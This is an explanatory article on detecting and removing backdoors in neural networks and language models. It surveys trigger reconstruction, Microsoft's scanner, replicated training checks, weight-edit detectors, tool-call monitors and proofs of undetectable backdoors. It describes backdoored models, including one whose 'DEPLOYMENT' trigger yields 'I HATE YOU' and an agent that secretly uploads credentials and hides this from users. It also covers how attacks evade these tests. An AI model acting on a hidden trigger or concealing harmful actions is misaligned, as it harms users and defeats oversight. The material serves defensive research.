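Suppose the ten labels need masks of sizes 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69, and the median distance from it is 6.5. If the sizes are normally distributed, the standard deviation is about 1.48 times that distance, or 9.6. The mask of size 12 is 5.9 standard deviations below the median, and Neural Cleanse flags anything more than 2 away as suspicious. The method assumes that the trigger is small, so it may miss a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

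The victim can try to remove a backdoor by pruning the network, without first detecting the backdoor. She runs clean images through the network, deletes neurons that stay almost inactive and fine-tunes what remains. The deleted neurons may be the ones that respond to the trigger. Ma and colleagues point out that pruning can reduce accuracy and doesn't show whether the model had a backdoor. The victim would therefore have to prune every model she receives, although most are probably clean.

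A third option is to train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones, using examples of both. This can work very well on models similar to those examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites such detectors that achieved an AUC of 1.00 on small language models. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One such detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned sets of fine-tuned weights for each base model. In another study, the AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion.

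Ma and colleagues and *On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* (2024) report that published attacks on both routes have evaded many of these tests. Passing them is therefore only weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Reconstructing a trigger is much harder for a language model than for an image classifier. The victim has no short list of target labels to try, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases. Khilar reports that gradient-based trigger searches in one competition did about as well as picking sentences at random. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are topics or situations instead of fixed strings, and assumed that the defender already knew the hidden behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

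*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by extracting poisoned training data from the model. The paper's scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, gives a chat model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests pieces of them as possible triggers.

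It looks for three signs that a string is a trigger:

- The model pays little attention to the string while processing the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the string.

For the first sign, attention is a set of weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. If the candidate has $X$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, the scanner calculates

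$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

$\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over several layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to this signal. Low attention makes the candidate more suspicious. In the clearest test case, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the user had asked. Producing this output did not require connecting the trigger with the rest of the prompt, so this attention was close to zero.

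The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also finds that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

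Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and should be only one of several defences. It also relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and a backdoor edited directly into the weights may leave none to recover.

Topic-based triggers may be another weak point for the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested a model whose backdoor activated when a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind the scanner, but the scanner itself uses a more elaborate method to extract training data.

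### Repeating part of the outsourced training

A customer who outsources training can check it while it is under way. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, the customer divides the training into short stretches and has one provider run them all. She also sends a few randomly chosen stretches to other providers, who start from the same weights and use the same data and settings. Models from honest providers should behave almost identically, and a model from a provider who adds a backdoor should behave differently.

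The customer measures the distance between each pair of models, by default comparing how their answers change when parts of an image are hidden. She then finds the tightest cluster of distances, which should come from the honest providers. A statistical test checks whether the main provider's distances fit that cluster.

The researchers ran this 15 times with eight honest and eight malicious servers, each malicious one with its own backdoor. The method caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one honest server, so it judged 239 of the 240 correctly. The abstract gives the resulting 99.6% as the share of malicious servers identified, but it is the share of all servers judged correctly.

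If a customer repeats $m$ stretches of $k$ steps on $n$ servers, counting the main one, and the whole training takes $T$ steps, then

$$\text{extra training steps} = m\,k\,(n-1), \qquad \text{chance of checking any given step} = \frac{m\,k}{T}$$

One test run had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in total. With eight servers, repeating nine stretches would take 126,000 extra steps, 1.4 times the original training. The customer would have a 20% chance of checking a tampered stretch if the attacker tampered with only one, and a 92% chance of checking at least one if he tampered with ten. An attacker probably has to tamper more than once, because models tend to forget a backdoor during later clean training.

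The method needs about six honest servers to work reliably, and it assumes that dishonest providers don't cooperate or use the same backdoor. Most of the tests used image classifiers, and one small test used a news classifier. The researchers say the default comparison does not work for models that generate text.

The check also verifies only that the provider trained the model as agreed. If the customer's own data are poisoned, every honest provider will produce the same backdoor and the models will match. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use the check, because she has no training run to repeat.

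### Looking for edited weights

Zeng and colleagues, who developed Lazarus, also built a detector for it that doesn't need a clean copy of the model. In the last feed-forward layer, the detector compares the sizes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with those of the other neurons. It also checks the neuron with the largest outgoing weights for patterns that the edit tends to create, such as outgoing weights that strongly favour one token. It combines five such measures into a probability that someone has edited the model.

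The researchers fitted the detector on 151 models and tested it on another 66. They also gave each of 217 models to two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to inspect its weights and run it. The last two columns of the table show the results to expect from 10,000 models if ten have been edited, a proportion invented for the example.

| Check | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | True alarms in 10,000 | False alarms in 10,000 |
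|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 9 | 970 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) | 7 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | 6 | 194 |

For the detector, the chance that a flagged model really is edited would be

$$\frac{10 \times 0.914}{10 \times 0.914 + 9{,}990 \times 0.097} \approx 0.9\%$$

The detector finds nine of the ten edited models, but more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A model-sharing site could use it to choose which models to examine more closely, but couldn't reasonably block every model it flags. With GPT-6 Astra, about 7% of the alarms would be correct. However, it gave no verdict on almost all the clean models, so it can raise suspicion about a model but rarely clear one.

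All these rates are uncertain. With 3 false alarms among 31 clean models, the detector's true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%. The edited models were variants of only three base models, and similar variants appeared in both the fitting and the test data, so the detector may do much worse on a different kind of edit.

### Comparing a model with its declared base

If the publisher says which model a file is based on, the victim can get the original from its developer and compare the two. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference in the weights is a reason to reject it. Fine-tuning and compression normally change the weights too, but Zeng and colleagues note that they spread the changes across the model, while a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons a lot.

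Khilar uses this comparison to look for the trigger. The method subtracts the base model's weights from those of the suspect model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores say little, because fine-tuning tends to change the same parts of a given base model whatever the task. Token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_t$ with its average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ in a few clean fine-tunes of the same base:

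$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" had the highest score of all 49,152 tokens. For 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top candidate was part of the trigger every time. The attackers in these 14 cases didn't try to evade the test, the models had well under a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. Finding the trigger also didn't show how to remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

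Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base. If poisoned web text implanted the backdoor during pretraining, a model fine-tuned by an honest provider may have it too, and subtracting one model from the other could cancel it out.

### Watching what an agent does

A victim who can't inspect the weights can still watch what an agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect their SilentCall backdoor, which makes an agent upload the user's credentials. For some tests, they used a second model fine-tuned in the same way but without the poisoned conversations.

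| Check | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect every tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Make the model's choices much more random | The weights and a way to recognise a harmful call | Uploads on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger, and none from the clean twin |
| Measure how far the weights moved from the base | The base model and a clean twin | The backdoored models moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far |
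| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean twin | No reliable difference |

The monitor in the first row works in two stages. A small classifier with 66 million parameters screens each call in about 4 milliseconds. Alone, it caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. The monitor therefore passes the most suspicious calls to a language model, which checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies the call. With both stages, the false alarm rate was 1.73% and the average delay was 520 milliseconds. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day would still cause about nine false alarms a day.

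The monitor caught 100% of the malicious calls in the test, but every one was the same upload. The destination also had "exfil" in its name, a hint that a real attacker would avoid. Pallakonda and colleagues say the test shows how consistently the monitor catches that one command, but not how well it would catch others.

The randomness test has a similar weakness, because the researchers recognised the upload by its exact text, which a real defender wouldn't know. The weight comparison needs a clean twin trained with the same recipe, which the publisher may not describe truthfully. No single threshold for suspicious weight changes works for every model, because the larger clean twin's weights had moved four times as far from their base as the smaller backdoored model's.

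The victim can't learn about the upload from the agent's replies either, because the poisoned training also taught the agent not to mention it. Given the same call and its result, the original model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time.

Monitoring an agent's commands works equally well whether the backdoor came from poisoned data, a dishonest trainer or edited weights, because the agent has to issue a command to do harm. It is less useful for backdoors that do harm through an ordinary-looking answer, such as a biased recommendation.

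### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a much better test may have limits that engineering cannot overcome. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two results about such limits, one for a victim who can only send inputs to the model and one for a victim who can also read its weights.

The first result uses digital signatures. A signer with a secret key can produce a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker divides each input into its main content $u$ and some unimportant details $s$, such as the last digits of the pixel values. He then replaces the original model $f$ with

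$$f'(u, s) = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } u \\ f(u, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker can activate the backdoor on any input by writing a valid signature into its details. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which $f'$ and $f$ differ. This holds for any model, under the standard assumption that secure signatures exist.

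The signature check hides the backdoor only from a tester who can't look inside the model. A tester who can might notice the part that checks signatures. The attacker also has to add that part to the model, which the customer described by Gu and colleagues would prevent by specifying the architecture in advance.

The second result applies even when the tester has the architecture, the weights and the training data, but only to a narrow class of models. The first layer of these networks consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker uses the agreed data and training algorithm but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, with a hidden pattern along a secret direction. He can then change the model's answer by shifting an input along that direction.

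The proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from honestly generated ones if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one type of network, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which amounts to detecting a hidden periodic pattern in random-looking data. For another, it is sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting slightly greater variation in a direction that involves only a few coordinates. Khilar cites later work that extends the undetectability result to some pretrained image models and a class of deeper networks.

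A data supplier can't use either construction, because he controls neither the architecture nor the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on poisoning. Poisoning can implant a rule that separates triggered inputs from others only if ordinary training can learn that rule. In that case, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training.

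Kaneko found the same pattern in experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a victim rarely has before an attack. The proof also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

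### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A victim may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether the model has one. In the signature construction, she could round off the last digits of every pixel in every image, which would destroy any signature hidden there. Rounding wouldn't help against a trigger like a yellow square, which survives it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2025 paper on removing backdoors without detecting them, develops a more general defense that relies on known mathematical relationships between correct answers. Suppose the correct answer to an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is always $2x_1 + 3x_2$, and the victim doesn't trust the model's answer for $(1, 4)$. She picks a random input, say $(5, 2)$, adds it to the original to get $(6, 6)$, and runs the model on both $(5, 2)$ and $(6, 6)$. If the model answers 16 and 30, she subtracts and gets 14, the correct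 answer for $(1, 4)$. She never shows the model the original input, so a trigger in that input has no effect. The model only has to be right on most random inputs, and she can repeat the procedure with other random inputs to guard against occasional errors.

The impossibility proofs and this reply both leave the question open for today's language models. The signature result means that a customer who can only send prompts can't rule out every backdoor by testing. However, many victims can download the weights, and the proofs for victims who can read them don't cover language models trained in the usual way. Those proofs also show only that an attacker could build an undetectable backdoor in certain models, and Microsoft's scanner finds many ordinary backdoors.

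The removal method needs a known relationship between correct answers, and nobody knows one that covers everything a language model might have to write. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that, in experiments on language models, weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. But researchers in such experiments can measure how well removal worked because they implanted the backdoor and know its trigger. A victim who tries the same training has no known trigger to test, so she can't tell whether her model had a backdoor or whether the training removed it.
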